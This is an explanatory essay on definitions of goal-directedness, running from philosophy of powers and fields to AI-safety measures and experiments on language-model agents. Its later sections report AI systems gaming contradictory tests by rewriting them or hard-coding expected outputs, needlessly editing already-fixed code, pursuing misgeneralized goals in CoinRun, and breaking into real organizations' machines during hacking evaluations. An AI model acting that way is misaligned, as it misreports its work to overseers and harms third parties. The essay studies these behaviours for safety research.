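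Philosophers have several views of what this directedness is. One is that physical powers resemble thoughts, which can be about things that do not exist. This contradicts Brentano, who held that nothing merely physical has this feature. Another is that directedness is a relation between properties, which can hold even when nothing has the second property. The philosopher Nick Kroll treats being directed at an end as a basic fact that needs no further analysis.

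All three allow a power to exist without its outcome, but Tugby acknowledges a difficulty with impossible outcomes. It is unclear what power Hobbes could have had to square the circle, since nothing could count as exercising it. It is also unsettled how much plasticity and persistence a power needs to count as goal-directed. If a little is enough, the ball in the bowl qualifies, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright seems willing to regard all powers as goal-directed in some sense.

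A more basic worry is that appealing to powers restates the problem without solving it. Like the counterfactuals, powers leave open which of the cat's several tendencies is at work as it crouches. If the answer lies in the state of its brain, neuroscience supplies it, not the appeal to powers. The answer could instead be a further basic fact about what the cat is directed at, but no one has explained how to discover that fact.

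### Guidance from a surrounding field

McShea and Babcock place the source of direction outside the thing that moves. They explain why with the sunflower, whose internal mechanisms turn its head but contain no information about where the sun is. The light around the plant supplies that information, and if a passing animal bends the stem, the light guides it back. The source must be outside the thing being guided, but it can still be inside the organism. In an embryo, for example, cells release molecules that form gradients across many cells, and these gradients, which are outside each cell but inside the embryo, direct what each cell becomes.

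The accidental duplicate is no problem for this account, because fields would guide a swamp cat as they guide any other cat. But an absent object produces no field, so once the ship has left, nothing guides the torpedo toward it. This is the missing goal-object problem again, with a field in place of the 1943 paper's signals. A young sunflower presents the same difficulty, since its head swings back to the east during the night, before there is any sunlight to follow. But an internal daily rhythm controls the movement, and McShea and Babcock count such rhythms as fields. They also suggest that fields in the brain may underlie wanting. The waiting cat might therefore have a field to guide it, but an unseen field in the brain is much less definite than the light around a plant.

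The field also does not seem to determine the goal. In the same beam, a light-seeking machine would approach the lamp and a light-avoiding one would back away. The light guides both, so the difference in their goals has to come from how each machine responds. Field theory explains where a system gets its information more convincingly than it explains the system's goal.

### When failure makes a difference

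In 2025 Barandiaran and Rama returned to the idea of need and extended it from the body to behavior. Their organizational account bases goals on how a system maintains itself. A living body maintains itself through metabolism. An animal's habits can do something similar, because using a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it, and habits come to depend on one another. They write that a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but a web of habits makes up an identity that the animal's actions can support or damage.

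They deny that a goal is simply the state in which a system tends to settle. If it were, a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. A goal has to shape the whole course of an action. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking in order to find it, though he does bend down in order to pick it up. A system with a goal must also be able to adjust to disturbances or change its method during the action, and success or failure must affect what it does next. A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating its program does not meet this last condition, and neither does a robot that stops and records the word "failed" if nothing else follows.

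On this account, goals are nested. In one example, a party guest wants ginger ale, finds none in the refrigerator or pantry, and tries a shop and then a café. If those had failed too, he might have settled for another drink, which would suggest that the ginger ale served some wider goal. Likewise, if the cat leaves the mousehole and starts stalking birds, it was probably after prey in general. A goal can also be out of reach, as when a migrating bird flies to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined.

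Barandiaran and Rama say more than their rivals about what failure involves, but their case for excluding machines is weaker than it looks. A heating system that switched to a second boiler when the first one failed would adjust to disturbances, change its method and respond to failure. It would be excluded only because it lacks a self-maintaining web of habits. That requirement is also doubtful for people, who sometimes set out to break up their own habits. A man who gives up his work, friends and routines to enter a monastery is pursuing a goal that destroys much of his old identity. McShea and Babcock make a similar complaint about organizational accounts, which focus on self-maintenance although embryos and people with plans aim at becoming something new.

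The torpedo in the table below is the one whose ship has left. "Yes" means that the account gives the system a goal.

| Account | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat | Torpedo with no target | Cat at an empty mousehole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Need** (Jonas) | No | No; it serves the users' purpose | No; it serves the purpose of those who fired it | Yes, but no clear verdict on mouse or vole |
| **Value** (Bedau) | No, unless its return benefits something | Yes, if it benefits the users | No clear verdict; probably yes, if intended value is enough | Yes, but no clear verdict on mouse or vole |
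| **History** (Wright, Millikan) | No | Yes, through its design | Yes, through its design: to hit a ship | Yes: to catch prey; no for a cat formed by accident, until it learns |
| **Powers** (Tugby) | No clear verdict; depends on the threshold | Yes, if it is plastic and persistent enough | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, but no clear verdict on which power is at work |
| **Fields** (McShea and Babcock) | Yes, to a very low degree | No clear verdict; the setting comes from the dial, not a field | Not toward a ship, since no sound reaches it | No clear verdict; depends on fields in the brain |
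| **Organization** (Barandiaran and Rama) | No | No | No | Yes, if failure affects what it does next |

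## Whether definitions of goal-directed AI admit balls, thermostats and retry loops

AI safety researchers have a practical reason for wanting to know which systems have goals. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Discovering Agents* that an AI system that competently pursues a goal might be dangerous, because the pursuit can go wrong in situations its designers did not anticipate. Several researchers have therefore written new definitions of goal-directedness. Most of these are based on behavior, as the 1943 definition was, so the ball in a bowl and the thermostat are again obvious test cases.

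### Convergence on a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint defines an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. This is close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly nudging an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, later steps bring it back to 1.414. (Flint says that this works from any number the computer can store, but a negative one would lead to −1.414.)

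Flint readily accepts that his definition admits a ball in a valley. He then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier would stop the ball on its own, but the robot could lift the ball over it. For Flint, the two systems differ in robustness, and many other systems lie between them.

A house with a thermostat passes the same test, although Flint does not discuss whether it does. It differs from the ball in a further property, which he calls retargetability. Changing a few bits in a digital thermostat's memory gives it a new target temperature, whereas no microscopic change will make a ball roll somewhere else. Flint suggests that this property may point toward the idea of an agent, but he does not require it of an optimizing system.

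The definition does exclude some systems, such as billiard balls bouncing around a table. If someone moves one ball, all of them will probably come to rest in different places than they otherwise would have. It also excludes a satellite, which stays in its new orbit when pushed out of the old one.

Kenton and colleagues object that Flint doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint leaves this open deliberately. In his view, many systems have no such division, and a tree, for example, has no separate part that does the growing.

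### The bottle cap

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), Filan criticized a different definition, under which a system optimizes for an outcome if there is more of that outcome than there would be if the system were absent or its parts were scrambled at random. A bottle cap would count as optimizing for water in the bottle, because the bottle would hold less water without it. A person's liver would count as optimizing for money, because the person could not earn any if it failed.

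A cap keeps water in a bottle, but Flint's definition excludes it because a drop that gets outside has no tendency to go back in. The definition would admit a funnel in the neck of the bottle, because drops landing anywhere on the funnel would run down into the bottle, just as a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom.

Flint replies that there is no answer to whether the liver of a person earning money does the optimizing. The person is part of an optimizing system, and the question is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This reply is reasonable for livers but less helpful for AI systems, because an engineer may need to know which component to change or switch off.

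The definition Filan criticized is also too narrow, as he later showed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose one robot tidies a room while another stands by, ready to take over if the first breaks down. The room would have been just as tidy without the first robot, so by this definition the first robot was not optimizing for tidiness, even though it did all the tidying.

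Filan concluded that whether a system is an agent depends on how it works internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an influential paper on AI systems that might develop their own goals during training, takes the same position. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system runs an optimization algorithm, such as one that searches through possible plans and picks those that score well on some objective. This excludes balls, bottle caps and thermostats, which do not search through anything. But applying the test requires looking inside the system, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had hoped to avoid.

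### If the action had a different effect

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse moves the way it chooses 75 percent of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent, and if it chooses left, 30 percent. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will then choose left, so its choice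 depends on the effects of choosing each side.

Kenton and colleagues do not discuss the ball, but it seems to fail their test. If a ridge of putty blocks its path, the ball keeps pressing against the putty, even though going around would take it to the bottom.

Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. Perry had made nearly the same point in 1917 about a furnace with disconnected radiators. But designers who knew about the cooling device would have wired the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

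Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a system's behavior. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the system will not adapt to a change in what its actions do, so they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

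The overbreadth objection returns if the creation process may be included. A bottle cap and its manufacturer then form an agent too, since the manufacturer would have made a different cap for a wider bottle. That is true, but it is a fact about the manufacturer rather than the cap. Taylor would have recognized this argument, because he thought that a machine's purposes always came from people.

The test's result also depends on how someone draws the model. The test requires a distinction between ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, and "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that nothing defines this distinction. They describe two models of essentially the same mouse, one with mechanism variables and one without, and Kenton and colleagues' test finds an agent only in the first.

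### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. They define a decision as goal-directed toward a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimizes that function.

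The measure of goal-directedness compares a system's actual choices with the predictions of models of decision-makers at every level of success at the goal, from the worst possible, through random choice, to the best possible. The model at each level chooses as randomly as that level of success allows, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal. The system's score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best-predicting model assigned to the actions taken, minus the same average for blind guessing.

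Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8 and scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing would score ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always goes away from it, because consistently avoiding something is no more likely to be an accident than consistently seeking it.

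MacDermott and colleagues do not apply the measure to balls, but the calculation is not specific to mice. Suppose the ball is to the left or right of the bottom, and the "decision" is which way it rolls. It always rolls toward the bottom, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A thermostat that always switches the heating the right way also scores 0.69. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a thermostat that chooses between on and off a hundred times, and picks the only best option each time, scores about 69.

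The ball's score depends on which outcome the modeler asks about. Forcing the ball to start uphill would not change where it finally comes to rest, so its goal-directedness toward resting at the bottom is zero. The bottle cap's score also depends on the modeler's choices. If staying on is its only option, it scores ln 1, which is zero, but if the modeler adds "coming off" as a second option, it can score ln 2, or about 0.69.

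MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their goal-directedness score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would not be very informative. They recommend treating the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and a low score does not prove that the system has no goal.

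The measure does handle outcomes that are too easy to reach well. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a simulated agent had to reach a goal square on a small grid without falling off a cliff. With a single goal square, the best policy scored 37.8. As they enlarged the goal, the score fell to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. More policies succeed when the goal is large, so success is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming at it. For much the same reason, Sommerhoff had excluded outcomes that would happen anyway.

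Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the measure on two stranger cases. In one, they replace the mouse with a stone, which cannot move toward the cheese or away from it. In the other, they replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that random behavior is indistinguishable from optimal behavior in both cases. They grant that a result in MacDermott and colleagues' paper may resolve the stone case, since it rules out goal-directedness toward anything a system cannot affect. But they think the answer for the black hole depends on how the modeler formalizes the case.

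The black hole seems less troublesome than they suggest. If every policy leads to the same value, the only model available is the most random policy, which predicts no better than guessing, so the score is zero. But the ball supports their broader conclusion that such measures only show how well a formal model fits a system. The ball gets the same score as the perfect mouse because the model represents both as having a choice, and the mathematics does not show whether either really has one.

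### Ten blind attempts

Retry loops, which are common in programming, raise the problem today. A script prompts a language model to write a program, then runs a set of tests. If any test fails, the script discards the program and repeats the same request. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of passing, the script succeeds within ten attempts about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), even though the errors never change the request.

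That figure holds only if the attempts are independent. If the model always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, its average pass rate is also 30 percent, but repeating the request does not help.

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the results and acts again. It could read the error message and change the program accordingly. If this raises its chance of passing to 60 percent after the first failure, it will succeed within two attempts 72 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the blind script. Within ten attempts, both will nearly always succeed, so someone who records only the final result will see little difference between them.

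Under Flint's definition, the blind script and the agent are both optimizing systems. The target is a program that passes the tests, and either system can reach it from any faulty program. If someone scrambles the file between attempts, the script will recover at least as well as the agent, because it replaces the file on each attempt anyway.

The blind script and the agent perform differently under other disturbances. Suppose someone changes the tests so that they call a function by a new name, while the request still gives the old one. Every program the blind script obtains will use the old name and fail, whereas the agent can read that the new name is missing and supply it. On Flint's account, this makes the agent more robust than the script, which is a difference of degree.

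Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent and the retry loop differ in kind. Changing the tests changes what writing a given program achieves, and only the agent responds by writing a different program. Their definition therefore separates the two more clearly than the other definitions do, without including the process that created either one.

One complication is that the agent's underlying model does not change between attempts. *General agents contain world models* (2025) treats an agent as a map from histories and goals to actions. On that description, the agent's policy is the same before and after it reads the error, and outputs different actions because the history is different. Whether the policy has changed depends on whether it covers a single attempt or the whole run. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of learning suggests that it covers a single attempt, since their mouse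 adapts by learning from earlier trials. But then the verdict depends on where someone divides the run into trials.

Both systems score above zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model chooses among 1,000 candidate programs and only one passes. An attempt with a 30 percent chance of success then scores about 1.5 out of a possible 6.9, and one with a 60 percent chance scores about 3.5. The agent's second attempt scores higher because it is more likely to pass, and a blind script with a better model would score the same without reading anything.

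*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that searches for something that meets an objective. This definition easily excludes the ball and the bottle cap, but it may include a script that blindly generates candidate programs and keeps the first one that passes. It may also exclude an agent that reads the error and goes straight to the right correction without searching.

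The 1943 definition could describe the difference between the blind script and the agent quite well. Both use the error to determine whether to try again, but the agent also uses it to determine what to try next.

### Training in the place of selection

None of these behavioral tests depends on how a system came to behave as it does. In biology, accounts based on natural selection identify a trait's function from its history, and training might play the same role for an AI system.

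Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, builds on Dretske's theory that an agent must have learned to respond selectively to features of its environment. This excludes thermostats, because people design their responses. But Butlin thinks the theory admits too much, because AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to respond selectively. For each training image, AlexNet assigned probabilities to 1,000 labels, and the training algorithm adjusted its weights toward the correct answer. AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but Butlin thinks it pursues no goal.

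He therefore also requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it takes account of how outputs affect later inputs and promotes success over a whole episode of interaction. AlexNet fails this second condition because its answer about one image has no effect on which image comes next.

Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, meets it. The method keeps an estimate of how much future reward each action will bring, and corrects the estimate by

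*R* + γ*Q*(next) − *Q*(current)

*R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(next) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, *Q*(current) is the estimate for the action just taken, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that opening a file brings no reward but lets the system fix a fault, which brings a reward of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for opening the file is 0, then once the system has learned that the fix is worth 10, the correction for opening the file is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9. The system comes to open the file because of what it can do afterwards, which is close to what Perry had found missing from the furnace.

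Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about whether a system trained by reinforcement learning is still an agent after training stops. Butlin holds that it is, because its behavior still results from the right kind of history. Kenton and colleagues hold that the frozen policy, taken alone, is generally not an agent because it can no longer adapt. Butlin also denies that a system is an agent if it learned to imitate such a policy from labeled examples, even if the two behave identically. He accepts a similar conclusion about a person who forms by accident in a swamp.

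A language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent on this view, since its outputs do not affect its inputs during training. But Butlin allows that a model might qualify if it could predict how a user would respond and evaluate the conversations that might follow, because it could then choose its words for their later effects. An agent that reads an error and tries something new may be doing something like this, so its training history alone may not settle whether it qualifies. The script that retries blindly has itself learned nothing, even if it calls a model that has.

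*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) pursues the comparison with selection, suggesting that the function of a pattern of weights lies in its contribution to reducing the model's error during training. It also notes a crucial difference, that mutations are random whereas training adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces error. This difference does not seem to weaken the comparison much. On selection-based accounts, a trait has a function if it is there because of what it does, and a weight that training adjusted because the change would reduce error meets that condition rather directly.

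It is harder to say which standard the training sets. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that functions can change, and that later training on human feedback can give a language model a new one, such as answering questions to a user's satisfaction. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also uses the training process to determine what counts as success, and distinguishes the first stage, predicting text, from the second, in which a separate model stands in for human reviewers. If a model trained in both stages reproduces a common programming mistake, its training history may support calling the result either a success at predicting text or a failure by the standard of the second stage.

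### What a low score costs

There is a good case for counting simple systems as weakly goal-directed. Engineers can turn the blind script into an agent gradually, by including the last error in the next request, then letting the model edit the file, then letting it look up documentation. Each addition lets the system overcome a few more obstacles, but none is obviously the point at which it acquires a goal. Under a yes-or-no definition, one addition has to be that point, whereas a scale can register each as a small increase in goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage of their measure over that of Kenton and colleagues.

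Flint's version still excludes the billiard balls, the satellite and the bottle cap, so the scale does not have to make the term empty, as Nagel feared it would.

But people also classify AI systems so that they can treat some of them differently, which requires a threshold. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes graded levels, even the lowest of which requires basic adaptive behavior toward a goal in a narrow domain. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, reports a scale on which a system scores zero for purpose if it has no representation of a goal and is purely reactive. A thermostat is hard to score on this scale because it is purely reactive, but its setting arguably represents a goal.

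*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats the thermostat's setting as a minimal mandate but denies that the thermostat is an agent, because it only compares the temperature with the setting and does not appraise what the situation calls for. This is the usual verdict, but it depends heavily on what counts as appraisal. A retry script that only checks whether the tests passed is presumably not an agent either, while a system that interprets the error messages has a better claim to be one.

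A single score for goal-directedness also doesn't show which obstacles a system can get around, which is what an engineer most needs to know when deciding how to contain it. With enough attempts, the blind script may pass the tests more often than a careful agent that tries only twice. But if someone puts a password on a folder they both need, the script will fail in the same way every time, while the agent may look for another way in.

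## AI agents whose goal is missing or ambiguous

A developer tells a language-model agent to fix a reported bug that makes a program miscount the days in a leap year. But a colleague fixed the bug yesterday and forgot to close the report. The agent searches the code, runs the program, changes a line, runs the tests and changes another line. Because the bug no longer exists, it can't cause a wrong answer or a failed test. The agent therefore gets no signals from its goal-object, just as Scheffler's cat gets none from a mouse that isn't in the hole.

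The agent's prompt, tests and behavior may each suggest a different goal. The prompt is to repair the leap-year fault, so that is the natural description of what the agent is trying to do. The tests check only whether the program gives the right answers, and it already did, so an agent that aimed to pass them could leave the code alone. If the agent submits some change whether or not there was a fault, then a change is the outcome it reaches from different starting points, which is how Braithwaite and Nagel would have identified its goal.

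In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports after correctly fixing each bug. The right response was to leave the code alone, although the agents could add tests or comments without penalty. Across five models, the agents changed working code in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

An agent might do this partly because it never finds out that the fault has gone, but the results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that this is not the whole explanation.

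| Prompt | Recognized that the fault had gone | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 68% | 65% |
| Reproduce the fault, then fix it | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the fault, then fix it, or report that it is absent and change nothing | 81% | 80.5% |

Asking Sonnet to reproduce the fault made it more likely to notice that there was none, but it stopped more often only when the prompt also described stopping as an acceptable result. An agent whose only goal was to fix the reported fault would have no reason to edit the code after finding the fault gone. In 47 percent of the runs with needless edits, Sonnet made at least one change that had no meaningful effect on what the program did, so it was not always improving the program in some other way. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because most of the tasks such models train on require a change.

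The goal of making a change does not fit Sonnet's behavior either. In 150 further cases, the program contained a faulty repair and needed more work, yet Sonnet left the code alone in 71 percent of them. It may have wrongly judged the repair to be good, which would be a failure of ability and little evidence about its goal.

*Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a smaller experiment of this kind in which every model edited correct code in 60 to 90 percent of 50 runs. Any submitted change counted as an edit, including changes to tests and comments, which may explain part of the higher rates.

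### Tests that contradict the instructions

If somebody has already repaired the program, an agent can pass the tests without going against the developer's wishes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the two conflict by altering the tests for programming tasks so that no program could both follow the written specification and pass. In one version they changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In another they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it, so that the same function had to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. They instructed the models to follow the specification, leave the tests unmodified, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any model that passed had broken its instructions.

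OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the larger tasks with one altered answer, but only 2.9 percent of the short, self-contained ones. It passed 54 percent of the larger tasks with contradictory tests. Some models rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test's exact input and returned whatever the test expected, or created objects that counted as equal to anything. Some code counted the test's calls to a function so that the function could return 4 the first time and 5 the second.

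A correct program that passes contradictory tests is as impossible as Hobbes's square, so a model that passes them has not reached that goal, only the goal of making the tests report success. Models did this in several ways, which is good evidence of plasticity. In these runs, then, the behavior was directed at passing the tests at the expense of the specification.

Passing the tests may still have been a means to something else. The model may have been trying to please a user who seemed to care most about the tests, or to end a loop that kept reporting failure, since it could submit up to ten times. Zhong and colleagues found that on the short contradictory tasks, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, cheated more than 85 percent of the time when a looser prompt asked them to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Removing the request to pass the tests made little difference, so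 the models were not simply obeying it. The strict prompt, which told them to stop if they found a flawed test, reduced cheating to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3.

On the larger contradictory tasks, Zhong and colleagues also let the models end the run by sending a short message that flagged the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. If GPT-5's goal had been to pass the tests, it should have had little reason to take an exit that meant not passing them. Perhaps its goal was to finish in some acceptable way. But by offering the exit, the experimenters also told the model that stopping was allowed. Like the owner who offers the waiting cat some salmon, they may have changed the goal while testing for it.

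### The coin at the end of the level

An older experiment avoids this difficulty because its agents had no instructions to interpret. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and gets past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the far right, so an agent that sought the coin would have behaved the same way as one that sought the right-hand end.

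Langosco and colleagues then put the coin elsewhere. The agents still got past the obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, though they sometimes touched it on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up on the same game, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the agent was pursuing the coin in most levels.

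Moving the coin works well as a counterfactual test because the network's weights did not change between training and testing. Its tendency to run past a misplaced coin was therefore already present when every run ended at the coin. But the result still fits more than one goal, because the agent may have been heading for the wall at the end or simply moving right. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

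The training method also used a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. But the other component moved the agent past the wall, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic alone would be misleading.

The agent always started on the left, so even "moving right" could instead be described as getting as far as possible from its starting point. Rajcic and Søgaard make the general point that, for any goal consisting of several conditions, somebody can add another condition and ask which of the two goals the system has. An experiment can rule out only those rival goals that somebody has thought of.

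In practice, more varied training removes much of the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level.

### Not able or not trying

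The CoinRun agents could get through a level, so incompetence does not explain why they missed the coin. It is often harder to tell whether a language model fails because it lacks the ability or because it is not pursuing the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by first measuring what a model can do.

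In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement contains a random error, so it needs several to get a good estimate. In a separate task, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. From its errors there, Everitt and colleagues simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building. They define goal-directedness as

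(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose that choosing blocks at random gives towers averaging 15 centimeters, and that a model measures well enough to average 16.6. If its towers average 16.2, it has gained 1.2 of a possible 1.6 centimeters over random choice, so it scores 0.75. A less capable model that can average at most 16.2, and does, scores 1 because it is doing as well as it can.

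Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when measuring was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Adding "really go for it" to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it.

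The method makes real progress on the problem of failure, which defeated Braithwaite's original definition, because a model can get a perfect score without ever building the best tower. But it assumes that a short task on its own demands less motivation than a long one, and that the model can work out how the parts fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked the second assumption by reading the models' reasoning, and found that the plan was nearly always right.

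The measure also takes the goal from the prompt, so a low score cannot distinguish a model that makes little effort to build the tower from one that is also pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurement.

The formula also doesn't help when the goal is out of reach. If no sequence of actions could do better than random ones, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the fraction is undefined. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem for MacDermott and colleagues' measure. They remove the cheese from the mouse's grid, so that a mouse searching for it looks no different from one that wanders.

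Everitt and colleagues note that psychologists sometimes give people anagrams that have no solution and record how long each person keeps trying. This test could distinguish someone who is still searching from someone who has lost interest. But a person who soon works out that there is no solution would score badly, and an agent that keeps editing a program after finding it already repaired might score well.

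### Looking for the goal inside the model

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on how well anyone can predict what an agent will do in a new situation from its behavior alone, even if the agent uses a model of the world to guide its actions. An internal standard, such as a thermostat's setting, seemed to determine the goal where behavior could not, so it makes sense to look for a similar standard in a language model.

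In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through mazes toward a marked square. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict what was on each square of the maze from the model's internal activity. Even in the largest mazes, the probes placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. Together, the predictions formed a rough map of the maze as the model apparently represented it.

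Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with this map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. If the map is accurate, many of the model's errors came from a mistake about where things were rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

One reason for caution is that the model has only four moves, and in an open maze two of them are often right, so some wrong moves would fit a slightly different map by chance. Another is that the model's moves fitted the decoded map slightly worse, on average, than the real maze. They should have fitted it better if the model had been steering by it. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe, which picks a single square although the model's representation of the goal is spread over several. Allowing several candidate squares improved the fit, but it also made a fit easier to get.

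A more basic difficulty is that the probes find where the goal square is, but don't identify anything in the model that makes reaching it the goal. A model trying to avoid the square would need to represent its location just as accurately. The map is therefore closer to a thermostat's thermometer, which measures the temperature, than to its dial, which sets the target. The method would also fail if the goal-object were missing, because it selects the square with the highest probability of being the goal, even in a maze that has no goal.

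Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's moves by replacing parts of its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the points where their probes had worked had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either where the model processed the maze or just before it chose a move. Replacing all of the activity about the maze is more like showing the model a different maze than like turning a thermostat's dial to change what it does.

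Their mazes also contained a small case of multiple goals. When a maze had a key but no door, the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. The decoded map does not settle whether getting the key was briefly a goal or only a distraction.

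Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have recognizable internal traces. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights could not tell better than chance which task a network had learned. This result counts more against a general goal detector than against Arghal and colleagues, who studied the activity of one model on one kind of task. Another of their objections applies to both. A mouse may be searching for cheese even though it registers only something yellow, in which case its goal depends partly on its surroundings. The example of the thermostat beside a lamp raised a similar doubt.

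### Real systems in place of simulated ones

Companies test their models' hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and find a piece of secret text, the flag. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during such exercises. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

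In two of the incidents, the intended target became unreachable. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, concluded after some tests that the internet it could reach was a replica, and assumed neighboring machines were other contestants' targets. It broke into one and stopped when it recognized a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its target by giving it an address that another machine was using. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a machine that belonged to somebody else.

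The flag was not on any of the systems that these models attacked, so, like the chemists looking for coronium, they were searching for something where it could not be. Anthropic's experiments with the research model fit the goal of completing the exercise, or of being done with it, better than the goal of breaking into whatever it could reach. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it found its target gone, and offered it a working exit without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time. When it saw only unambiguous evidence that the systems around it were real, it never attacked them and always began looking for other simulated targets.

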